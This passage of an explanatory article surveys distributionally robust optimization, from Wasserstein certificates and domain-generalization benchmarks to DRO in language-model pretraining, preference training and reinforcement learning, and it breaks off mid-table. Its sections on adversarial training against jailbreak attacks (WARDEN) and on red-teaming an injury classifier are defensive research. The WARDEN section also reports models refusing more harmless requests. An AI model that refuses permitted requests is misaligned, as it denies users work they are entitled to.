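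With the squared loss $(\theta - z)^2$ and the cost $(z - z_i)^2$, the adversary's best move when $\gamma$ is above 1 is to shift $z_i$ away from the prediction $\theta$ by $1/(\gamma - 1)$ times its current distance from $\theta$. At $\gamma = 3$, a point at distance 2 moves to distance 3, and its loss rises from 4 to 9. The penalty, $\gamma$ times the cost, is $3 \times 1 = 3$, so $\phi_\gamma$ is 6. When $\gamma$ is 1 or below, the loss grows at least as fast as the penalty, and the adversary can move any point not already at the prediction away without limit.

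For networks too, if the loss is smooth in the input and $\gamma$ is larger than the loss's greatest curvature, with the cost scaled suitably, the expression inside the maximum is concave, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly. A large $\gamma$ corresponds to a small radius, so this works only for small to moderate changes. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, don't meet the smoothness condition, and finding their worst-case inputs is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues recommend smoother activations such as ELU.

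Each training step draws an example, moves it by gradient ascent, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss at the new point. As in Danskin's theorem, the learner can treat the moved point as fixed. This is a form of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to raise its loss. The usual version limits the change to every example separately:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ \max_{\|u\| \le \epsilon} \ \ell(\theta; z_i + u).$$

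A Wasserstein ball limits only how much the examples change on average, so the adversary may change one example a great deal and leave another alone. Training takes five to ten times as long as with ERM, about as long as other adversarial training methods. Sinha and colleagues prove that, under the smoothness and penalty conditions, the method approaches a stationary point at the usual rate for non-convex problems.

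### A certificate and its conditions

The dual also gives an upper limit on the worst-case loss around the true distribution. If losses are bounded, then with high probability, for all models, radii and penalties at once,

$$\max_{Q:\, W_c(Q, P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q\,\ell(\theta; Z) \ \le \ \gamma\rho + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) + \epsilon_n.$$

The error term $\epsilon_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ but grows with the complexity of the model class. The first two terms are computable after training if the maximization inside $\phi_\gamma$ is tractable, which again requires a smooth loss and a large $\gamma$.

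For a given $\gamma$, the certificate is tightest when $\rho$ equals the average cost of the adversary's moves on the training set. In the squared-loss example at $\gamma = 3$, this cost is $V/4$, where $V$ is the average training loss. At $\rho = V/4$, the certificate without $\epsilon_n$ is $2.25V$, which equals the average loss on the moved points. At $\rho = V/2$, it is $3V$, slightly above the true worst case of about $2.91V$.

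Sinha and colleagues first tested the method on points in a plane, labeled by whether they lay inside or outside a ring. Points inside made up 70% of the data, so a robust boundary should lie further out. Their method moved the boundary outward evenly in all directions with ELU activations but unevenly with ReLU. ERM and a simpler kind of adversarial training produced irregular boundaries.

On MNIST's handwritten digits, ERM and all four adversarial methods reached at least 99% test accuracy. When the researchers altered the test images, every adversarial method made fewer errors than ERM. The Wasserstein method did best against small alterations but worse than other adversarial methods against large ones. The concavity condition held for 98% of the training images, so the theory did not cover the other 2%.

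The certificate was higher than the measured worst-case test loss in both experiments, but the plotted values left out the error term $\epsilon_n$. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the full bound may be too large to be useful in security-critical applications. They suggest applying the dual directly to a set of test examples, which avoids the error term but certifies only the loss around those examples.

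A more recent use of Wasserstein DRO has a similar gap between theory and practice. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) trains optimization algorithms on sample problems and proves a guarantee for new problem distributions within a given radius. The radius the proof requires can shrink very slowly as samples accumulate, as with Wasserstein balls for high-dimensional data. It also shrinks more slowly the more steps the algorithm takes. The experiments therefore chose the radius by cross-validation, which doesn't show that the ball contains the true distribution.

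### New hospitals, cameras and image styles

Changing the image style or the hospital usually moves the data far in pixel distance, so a small Wasserstein ball is unlikely to contain the new data. In domain generalization, researchers instead train on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and test on another, such as sketches. Group DRO can treat the training domains as groups, but its guarantee covers only mixtures of those domains, so it does not cover sketches.

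*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the benchmark DomainBed and used it to compare nine methods under equal conditions. The study held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random training settings per method, and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the held-out domains, with training settings chosen on validation data from the training domains.

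| Dataset | What differs between domains | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Link between color and label | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | Rotation of digits | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | Source of photographs | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| PACS | Image style | 85.7 | 84.1 |
| Office-Home | Image style | 67.5 | 66.9 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 47.2 | 47.0 |
| DomainNet | Image style | 41.2 | 33.7 |
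| Average | | 67.0 | 65.5 |

Three quarters of the gap in the average comes from DomainNet, possibly because some of its domains are much harder than others and receive most of the weight, as in the earlier example of blurred photographs. Group DRO's average was also below ERM's when the settings were chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time (61.8% against 63.8%) or by using data from the test domain itself (68.4% against 68.9%). None of the other methods beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three procedures.

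Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strength partly to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images, and careful tuning. They add that the same techniques might improve other methods on other problems. They also believe that every domain generalization method assumes something stays the same across domains, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

Many of DomainBed's shifts are artificial. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. Some test on new domains, and others test on known domains in new proportions, which the paper calls subpopulation shift. The next table gives test scores, and higher is always better. The measures differ between datasets, but all scores are in percent except PovertyMap's, which is a correlation.

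| Dataset | Task and shift | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Animal photographs, new cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumor detection, new hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | Cell images, new laboratory batches | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecules, new structures | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat detection, new places and times | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments, worst known group | 56.0 | 70.0 |
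| FMoW | Satellite images, later years, worst region | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | Satellite images, new countries | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | Product reviews, new users | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | Code completion, new repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 |

Group DRO scored higher than ERM only on CivilComments, the one dataset with a pure subpopulation shift. Even there, its worst-group accuracy of 70.0% was far below ERM's average accuracy of 92.2%. Two methods designed for other kinds of shift reached about 66% in the worst group. Koh and colleagues attribute these two methods' gains to sampling the minority groups more often, so much of the benefit did not require DRO.

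On the other nine datasets, the theory gives group DRO no guarantee, though it doesn't imply that group DRO must do worse than ERM. Group DRO gives up some average performance to do better on the worst training domain, which may not help on a new domain. On Camelyon17 and Amazon, the difference between the two methods was smaller than the variation between training runs. The shifted data were not always inherently harder. On RxRx1, a model that also trained on data from the test batches reached 39.8%, compared with 29.9% for ERM without those data.

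Later work has confirmed that ERM is hard to beat on DomainBed, with some qualifications. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites ERM++, an improved version that outperformed all recent methods through additional tuning. But the paper proves that pooling all the domains is suboptimal when the relation between inputs and labels differs between domains. ERM that uses domain information can do better in that case. According to *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), combining several trained models also beats ERM on DomainBed, but this requires training them all.

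The choice of network can matter as much as the training method. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 59.8% for ERM on four DomainBed datasets and 61.9% for SAGM, a newer method, with the same network. ERM with a different pretrained network also averaged 61.9%, although its accuracy fell by five points on Terra Incognita. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) warns that average accuracy alone can be misleading. Its method minimizes a high quantile of the loss across domains and assumes that training and test domains are drawn independently from a common source. Such a quantile is hard to estimate with few training domains, as in DomainBed.

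### Failures that must almost never occur

Benchmarks of this kind measure accuracy over many examples, but in some uses a single failure could be catastrophic. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) call the aim of avoiding even one such failure "high-stakes reliability". A failure may come from a shift in the data, but it may also be so rare under the training distribution that it never appears during training. The researchers assume that people can recognize a failure but can check only tens of thousands of outputs during training, not hundreds of millions in use.

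Ziegler and colleagues' test task was to continue a short story without injuring any character. A language model proposed the next sentence, and a classifier rejected sentences that described an injury. A "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier accepted. The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labeled examples, then looked for its mistakes in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote new examples by hand. In the second, another model paraphrased those examples, and in the third, contractors used a tool that suggested changes. After each round, the researchers added the new examples to the training data and removed the same number of ordinary ones.

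Unlike reweighting, this can add examples that did not occur in the original data. The contractors also took about twice as long to find a mistake in the final classifier. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it (the 95% confidence interval for the last figure is 31 to 67 minutes). In a small sample that one researcher rated, the remaining mistakes tended to involve less severe or less explicit injuries.

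On ordinary data, the first and last classifiers both missed two of 2,447 injuries in a test set of 100,033 examples. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not have detected even a large improvement. At the observed rate, each classifier would miss about 2,000 injuries in 100 million similar examples. Much of the reliability came from a strict threshold, at which each classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences.

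Ziegler and colleagues present the work as exploratory. Their contractors often found borderline cases, while the researchers found clearer failures by searching differently. So even if one group took longer to find failures, that doesn't establish how often the system fails or how long someone using another approach would need.

### Reweighting adversarial losses

Adversarial training usually averages the losses on the altered examples, so a few dangerous ones can have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace this average with an f-divergence DRO objective. Their method, WARDEN, adds this objective to existing defenses that train a language model to refuse harmful requests even when someone has altered them. One adversary alters the requests, and a second reweights the resulting losses. The tests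 use a KL ball, so the objective is the earlier log-sum-exp form with temperature $\lambda + \kappa$. The constant $\kappa$ keeps the temperature above zero. One version of WARDEN solves for $\lambda$ in each batch, and another learns it gradually along with the model.

The tests used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 40 harmful requests, presented directly or through three kinds of attack. The table shows results for the version that solves for $\lambda$. CAT and CAPO are the existing defenses. Attack success is averaged over the four kinds of test, and all figures are percentages.

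| Model and defense | Attack success: defense alone | Attack success: with WARDEN | Harmless-request score: defense alone | Harmless-request score: with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.8 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 6.3 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
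| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 4.5 | 100 | 100 |

The largest reduction was on Mistral-7B with CAPO, where the existing defense had left many attacks successful. On Zephyr-7B with CAPO, attack success also fell by almost half, but so did the score on harmless requests. Part of the drop in attack success may therefore reflect the model refusing more requests of every kind. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues discuss this problem mainly for Llama-3-8B, where the learned version brought attack success to zero and the harmless-request score to 65%. Their figures for Zephyr-7B are worse.

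The strength of the reweighting also mattered. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, a radius of about 0.1 gave the lowest attack success. Larger values did worse, which the researchers attribute to too much weight on a few examples. With $\lambda$ fixed at 5, attack success was 53.6%, higher than with no reweighting. Each kind of attack was tested on only 40 requests, so one request can change its result by 2.5 points, and the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

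WARDEN's second adversary can put weight only on the altered examples that the first one produces, so Zhang, Birrell and colleagues say that the method doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks substantially different from those in training. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that adversarially trained models still fail on simple rewordings because their training covers the data distribution poorly. They use a generative model to produce a wider range of likely requests and responses for adversarial training, rather than reweighting examples, and report substantially higher robustness than earlier methods.

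## How is DRO used in training language models?

Researchers have applied DRO at three stages of training a language model. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from many sources, and DRO can set how much weight each source gets. In preference training, the model learns which of two responses people prefer, and DRO can emphasize the groups of people or the response pairs that the model fits worst. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on problems with checkable answers, and DRO can shift training toward harder ones. At every stage, a high loss can come from unpredictable text or wrong labels as well as from data the model hasn't learned well, and much of the design work goes into distinguishing these causes.

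### Worst-case topics in pretraining

Adding training text of one kind can make a language model worse at another kind. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 32 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When the researchers kept the number of reviews the same but added nine news sentences for every review sentence, the perplexity rose to 43. Smaller amounts of news had helped slightly, so the damage came from the imbalance.

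Applying CVaR to single sentences gave much worse results, with a perplexity above 80. The sentences with the highest loss were often garbled, and no real test set consists of garbled sentences. Oren and colleagues therefore let the adversary change only the shares of topics. They sorted the training sentences into ten topics with latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard clustering method for text. The adversary can raise a topic's share of the data from $p_z$ to at most $p_z/\alpha$, as in the capped group mixtures described earlier.

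Some topics are also harder to predict than others. Suppose the model's average loss per word is 4.2 on news and 3.8 on reviews. The adversary would put its weight on news, even if the model already predicts news about as well as possible. To correct for this, Oren and colleagues subtract a calibration term from each topic's loss. They estimate the term by training a bigram model, which predicts each word from the word before it, on each topic. If the bigram models have losses of 5.0 on news and 4.2 on reviews, the differences are −0.8 and −0.4, so the weight goes to reviews. The bigram losses can all be too high by the same amount without changing this result, because only the gap between topics matters. But the weight can go to the wrong topic if a bigram model falls much further short of the best possible predictions on one topic than on another.

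During training, the algorithm computes the worst-case weights from a running average of each topic's loss after this subtraction. Small values of $\alpha$ made training unstable, so Oren and colleagues never set $\alpha$ below 0.2 and gave every topic at least a tenth of its normal weight.

With the same Transformer network and 10% reviews in the training data, this method, topic CVaR, gave a perplexity on reviews 5.5 points lower than ERM did. This reversed about half of the increase caused by adding news. Topic CVaR also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Hotel reviews resemble restaurant reviews, so this is a modest step beyond the uncertainty set. Without the calibration term, training concentrated almost entirely on news, and the model did poorly on reviews. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and no news in the data, topic CVaR's perplexity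 was about 2 points higher than ERM's.

### DoReMi: a small model sets the proportions for a large one

The usual pretraining dataset is a mixture of domains such as web pages, books, code and scientific papers, and developers have to decide on the proportions. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to make this decision. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on default proportions.
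2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO over the domains.
3. Average the domain weights over all of step 2, and train the large model by ERM on data sampled in those proportions.

The uncertainty set in step 2 contains all mixtures of the domains. With $L_i(\theta)$ for the proxy's average loss per token in domain $i$ (a token is a word or part of a word) and $L_i^{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model's, the objective is

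$$\min_\theta \ \max_{q} \ \sum_i q_i \big( L_i(\theta) - L_i^{\text{ref}} \big).$$

The excess loss is the proxy model's loss minus the reference model's. It is low for text that neither model can predict and for text that both predict easily. It is high for text that the reference model predicts much better than the proxy does, which indicates that the proxy could still improve. The reference loss serves the same purpose as Oren and colleagues' bigram loss, but it is easier to compare with the proxy's loss because the two networks have the same size and design.

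DoReMi's code departs from the formula by setting the excess loss to zero on every token where the proxy's loss is lower than the reference model's, because the group DRO algorithm needs losses that are never negative. Suppose the proxy's loss is higher by 1 on half of a domain's tokens and lower by 1 on the other half. The domain's true excess loss is 0, but DoReMi computes 0.5. Domains on which the two models disagree a lot can therefore gain weight even if neither model is better overall.

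Step 3 turns DRO into a fixed reweighting. When losses are convex, training the same model with fixed weights from a DRO run can reproduce the DRO solution. DoReMi applies the weights to a model 30 times larger, with non-convex losses, so this result does not guarantee that they will work, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

The main experiment used The Pile, a public dataset with 22 domains whose creators had set the proportions by judgment. The two small models had 280 million parameters each, and the large one had 8 billion. Training the small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. DoReMi raised the share of web pages in the Common Crawl archive from 11% to 61% and the share of YouTube subtitles from 0.4% to 5%. It cut the share of arXiv scientific papers from 10.5% to 0.4%.

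The 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of an identical model trained on the default proportions. It matched the other model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Its perplexity was lower in all 22 domains, including arXiv papers, even though it was trained on far fewer of them. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, while extra text of medium difficulty helps in every domain.

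A larger proxy model did not give better proportions. The next table shows the log-perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter model, where lower is better.

| Proxy that set the proportions | Average over domains | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| None (default proportions) | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| 70 million parameters | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 150 million | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| 280 million | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| 1 billion | 1.54 | 1.58 |

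The billion-parameter proxy also gave most weight to a different collection of web text, which suggests that there is more than one good set of proportions, or that the procedure doesn't reliably find the best one.

The proxy, the only model that group DRO trained directly, did badly at this size. Its perplexity was higher than that of an ordinary billion-parameter model in all 22 domains, and it scored 2.11 on its worst domain, against 1.94 for the ordinary model. Yet an ordinary model trained on the proxy's proportions did better than one trained on the default proportions, averaging 1.83 against 1.87. Xie and colleagues suspect that scaling the losses in each batch works less well for large models than sampling the data in the desired proportions. DoReMi's gains are therefore evidence for its way of choosing data, but little evidence about whether DRO produces a robust language model.

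The gains were smaller on a second dataset, which Google had used for its GLaM model. The first run of DoReMi produced proportions that worked about as well as giving every domain an equal share. A second run, whose reference model was trained with the first run's proportions, produced proportions that worked as well as those GLaM's developers had tuned on some of the test tasks. DoReMi used no information about those tasks.

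### Tests against equal proportions

The comparison on The Pile doesn't show how much of the gain came from poor default domain weights. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared DoReMi and several other methods with the simplest alternative, giving every domain an equal share, which requires no extra training. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains from SlimPajama, a cleaned dataset of seven domains. The table gives the average test perplexity for equal shares and how much two of the methods changed it. Negative numbers are improvements.

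| Domains | Equal shares | DoReMi | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, Stack Exchange | 16.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| GitHub, C4 (web pages) | 36.0 | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| Books, Stack Exchange | 47.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| arXiv, books, Stack Exchange | 35.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Common Crawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | 41.6 | +6.9 | −0.2 |
| All seven | 26.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 |

DoReMi beat equal shares on three of the six datasets by small margins and did worse on the other three, two of them by large margins. None of the earlier methods beat equal shares on all six, not even a search that tried ten complete training runs with different proportions. When DoReMi's proportions came from much shorter runs, it did worse than equal shares on the same three datasets, this time by 1.8, 1.2 and 2.3 points, so its results depend heavily on how long the small models train.

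Chen and colleagues trace the failures to an assumption about how domains affect each other. They approximate the loss in domain $i$ after the next stage of training as

$$L_i^{\text{next}} = L_i - \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of domain $j$ and $A_{ij}$ measures how much training on $j$ helps with $i$. Fitted to actual training runs, this formula predicted the losses well. DoReMi's updates correspond to a matrix $A$ in which only the diagonal entries differ from zero, so they ignore any help that one domain gives another. Chen and colleagues' own method, Aioli, estimates the whole matrix during training by briefly trying different mixtures. It minimizes the average loss over domains, with no worst case. Across methods and datasets, those whose matrices were closer to the fitted one tended to do better, though this explained only about half of the variation.

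These experiments were small, with the longest runs using about 655 million tokens, while DoReMi's main run used up to 105 billion. They also measured average perplexity, whereas DoReMi minimizes the worst excess loss. The test is still relevant because Xie and colleagues had presented better average performance as DoReMi's main benefit. Together, the two papers show that learned proportions can greatly improve on a hand-picked default, but that a developer should first test equal shares.

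### Preferences that differ between groups

After pretraining, developers often train a model on preference data. Each example has a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that an annotator preferred, and a response $y_l$ that the annotator rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on such pairs directly, without first building a separate model of what people like. It compares the model $\pi_\theta$ with a frozen copy from before this stage, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

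$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \ell = \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta h}\big).$$

The number $h$ measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one. At the start $h$ is 0, so every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts toward the preferred response and rises if it shifts toward the rejected one. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its frozen copy.

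DPO minimizes the average of these losses, so a majority's preferences dominate. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead minimize the highest average loss in any group of annotators. The uncertainty set contains all mixtures of the groups' preference data, and the online algorithm for group DRO finds each group's weight. They also add the group's name to the prompt, so the model can answer the same question differently for different groups and their preferences need not conflict. However, this requires specifying each user's group when the model is used.

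To test on real opinions, they used multiple-choice survey questions about politics, religion, technology and other topics, which had been put to people in many countries. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions each. For each country, the most common answer was the preferred response and a random other answer was the rejected one. The researchers trained Gemma-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. They used the identity preference optimization (IPO) loss, $(h - 1/(2\beta))^2$, instead of the DPO loss. The IPO loss is smallest at a fixed value of $h$, so it doesn't reward the model for becoming ever more confident.

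Over five runs, the group-robust version had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO. It did this by giving more weight to two countries whose answers the model had ranked poorly from the start. However, the design doesn't account for disagreement within a country. If 51% of Egyptians choose one answer and 49% another, the first counts as Egypt's preference in the training data.

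This test did not include a version that weights the countries equally. Ramesh and colleagues did test equal weighting in simulations with two groups and 300 preference pairs. It came fairly close to the robust method when the groups differed only in size, but the robust method did clearly better when one group was also harder to learn. The earlier image and text experiments with group DRO had shown the same pattern. Ramesh and colleagues add that their method offers no significant advantage when the groups are equally large and equally hard.

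### Preference training without groups

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where future users' preferences differ from those in the data and nobody has labeled the groups. It uses two kinds of uncertainty set, each a ball around the distribution of complete examples (a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one).

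With the KL ball, high-loss pairs gain weight through the usual exponential formula, $e^{\ell/\tau}$. With the Wasserstein ball, computing the adversary's best move would be too expensive for a language model. Xu and colleagues use an approximation that holds for small balls and large samples. It adds a penalty to the average DPO loss:

$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell(z_i) + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n \sum_i \|\nabla_z\, \ell(z_i)\|^2}.$$

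The penalty grows with the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the examples, and all preference pairs keep equal weight. Words are discrete, so computing the gradient requires a continuous representation of them. A small change in that representation may not correspond to a plausible change in anyone's preferences.

In their first test, the researchers trained GPT-2 on artificial preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then scored it with rewards that shifted gradually from fear to anger. DPO did best when the rewards were close to the training preferences, but its score fell as the rewards shifted, while the scores of both robust versions stayed nearly constant. In a second test, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two quality measures at a time, such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust versions scored higher than DPO on five evaluation measures, three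 of which were not used in training.

The third test used Llama models of three sizes. For each prompt, the researchers generated ten responses, scored them with a reward model, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a preference pair. The table shows benchmark scores in percent. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, and the other benchmarks test reasoning or knowledge.

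| Model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 48 | 35 | 8 | 27 | 35 | 17 |
| 1B, KL ($\tau = 0.05$) | 56 | 36 | 8 | 26 | 32 | 18 |
| 1B, Wasserstein ($\rho = 0.01$) | 52 | 36 | 9 | 25 | 34 | 19 |
| 3B, DPO | 55 | 45 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 3B, KL ($\tau = 0.005$) | 74 | 46 | 19 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| 3B, Wasserstein ($\rho = 0.005$) | 62 | 45 | 6 | 25 | 36 | 30 |
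| 8B, DPO | 62 | 50 | 3 | 29 | 44 | 33 |
| 8B, KL ($\tau = 0.01$) | 75 | 51 | 22 | 31 | 36 | 37 |

The KL version followed instructions much better at every size. At 8 billion parameters it also gained 19 points on MATH but lost 8 on MUSR. Most other differences were a point or two. Xu and colleagues did not run the Wasserstein version on the largest model because of the computation it required.

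The cause of the large gains is unclear. DPO's score on MATH was lower for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the two smaller ones, which suggests that DPO training had damaged the larger model's mathematical ability. The KL version may have gained mostly by avoiding such damage. Overtraining doesn't seem to explain the difference in instruction following, because the smallest model scored 48% with DPO after two, four and six passes over the data. The temperatures were also very low. At $\tau = 0.01$, a pair whose loss is 0.05 above another's gets about 150 times the weight, so a few pairs can dominate training. The benchmarks measure abilities, so unlike the first two tests, this one doesn't show what happens when users' preferences change.

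Xu and colleagues prove that for models with a simple linear form, the robust parameters approach their ideal values at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Hu and colleagues found the same gap for grouped DRO, and in both cases a better proof might close it.

### Pairs with wrong labels

A method with a similar name and derivation does the opposite. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO for preference data in which some annotators have marked the worse response as the better one. They present it as DRO with a KL ball and describe it as optimizing against the worst case. The objective is

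$$-\beta' \log\Big( \frac1n \sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'} \Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss of pair $i$ and $\beta'$ is a temperature. The gradient gives each pair a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$, so pairs with a high loss lose weight. The reversal comes from a sign. Wu and colleagues maximize over nearby distributions, as in DRO, but what they maximize is the log-likelihood, which is the negative of the loss. The result is the most favorable distribution in the ball.

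Dr. DPO is tilted ERM with a negative tilt, $t = -1/\beta'$. Li, Beirami and colleagues used negative tilts to handle corrupted regression targets. Dr. DPO's objective never exceeds the average loss, so unlike a DRO objective, it is not an upper bound on the loss under nearby distributions.

The two methods weight mislabeled pairs very differently. Suppose a model has learned the general pattern with $\beta h = 2$, and 10% of the pairs have flipped labels. A correct pair then has a loss of 0.13 and a flipped one a loss of 2.13. With a temperature of 1, Xu and colleagues' KL version would give the flipped pairs 45% of the total weight, while Dr. DPO would give them 1.5%.

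Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on about 170,000 conversations with recorded preferences and flipped a fraction of the labels at random. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs that the model ranks the same way the annotator did. The win rate is how often GPT-4 picked the model's response over the one the annotator chose. The baseline rDPO corrects the DPO loss for an assumed rate of flipped labels.

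| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every noise level. It also did best without added flips, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the original data contain errors. On Llama-2-13B, its win rate was 63.7%, compared with 59.1% for DPO. Oddly, Dr. DPO's win rate was five points higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none, although its accuracy fell by more than seven points. Wrong labels should not improve a model's responses, so the win rates are weaker evidence than the accuracies.

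The flips were random, which suits Dr. DPO best. In the example above, the 10% of pairs could instead come from users who prefer the other response, and the losses and weights would be the same. Dr. DPO would then down-weight a minority's real preferences, whereas if the pairs were annotation mistakes, the KL version would up-weight them. The losses can't show which case applies, just as they can't determine the sign of the tilt, but group labels like those in Ramesh and colleagues' method can help.

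### Difficulty groups in reinforcement learning

Developers train models to reason by letting them attempt problems whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), whose "groups" are sets of answers to one problem. (Ramesh and colleagues use the same abbreviation for their own method, which is unrelated.) For each problem, the model writes $n$ answers, and answer $j$ receives a reward $r_j$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage,

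$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of four answers is correct, it has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the rewards. With four answers and a 5% chance of success on each, this happens 81% of the time.

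*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that GRPO wastes effort by sampling all problems equally often and generating the same number of answers for each. The paper's first method, Prompt-GDRO, sorts problems into bins by difficulty as training proceeds, based on how often at least one of eight answers to a problem was correct on recent attempts. A problem changes bins only when this rate crosses the boundary by some margin, so that chance results don't move it back and forth.

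The bins are the groups, and the uncertainty set contains all mixtures of them. An adversary uses exponential updates to raise the weights of bins with a high average loss. The loss is averaged over the problems in each bin, so a bin doesn't gain weight just because it contains many problems. The method scales the advantages by these weights and doesn't change how problems are sampled. Problems can move between bins during training, unlike in Waterbirds, where the groups are fixed. When the model learns to solve a problem, that problem leaves the hard bins. The worst case is therefore over a different partition of the data at each stage, and a guarantee for one partition doesn't carry over to the next.

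Panaganti and colleagues' adversary uses GRPO's training loss, which combines the advantages with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If it used the error rate instead, it would put its weight on problems that the model never solves, where all advantages are zero and extra weight has no effect on what the model learns from the rewards. GRPO's loss is only loosely related to difficulty. A problem's advantages sum to zero, so until the model has moved away from the version that generated the answers, the reward part of the loss averages to zero for both easy and hard problems. In the experiments, most of the weight went to three neighboring bins, which they call the "reasoning frontier".

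Their second method, Rollout-GDRO, keeps the weights equal and reduces noise in the gradients by changing how many answers the model writes for the problems in each bin, with the overall average fixed. The best allocation follows a square-root rule, so a bin with four times the variance gets twice as many answers. Panaganti and colleagues describe this as a second adversary, but reducing noise helps the learner, so the method doesn't train against a worst-case distribution as DRO does.

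They trained base models from the Qwen3 family on about 14,100 mathematics problems and compared each method with ordinary GRPO. The table gives the relative gain in the share of test problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-GDRO | +9.7% | +13.1% | +9.0% |
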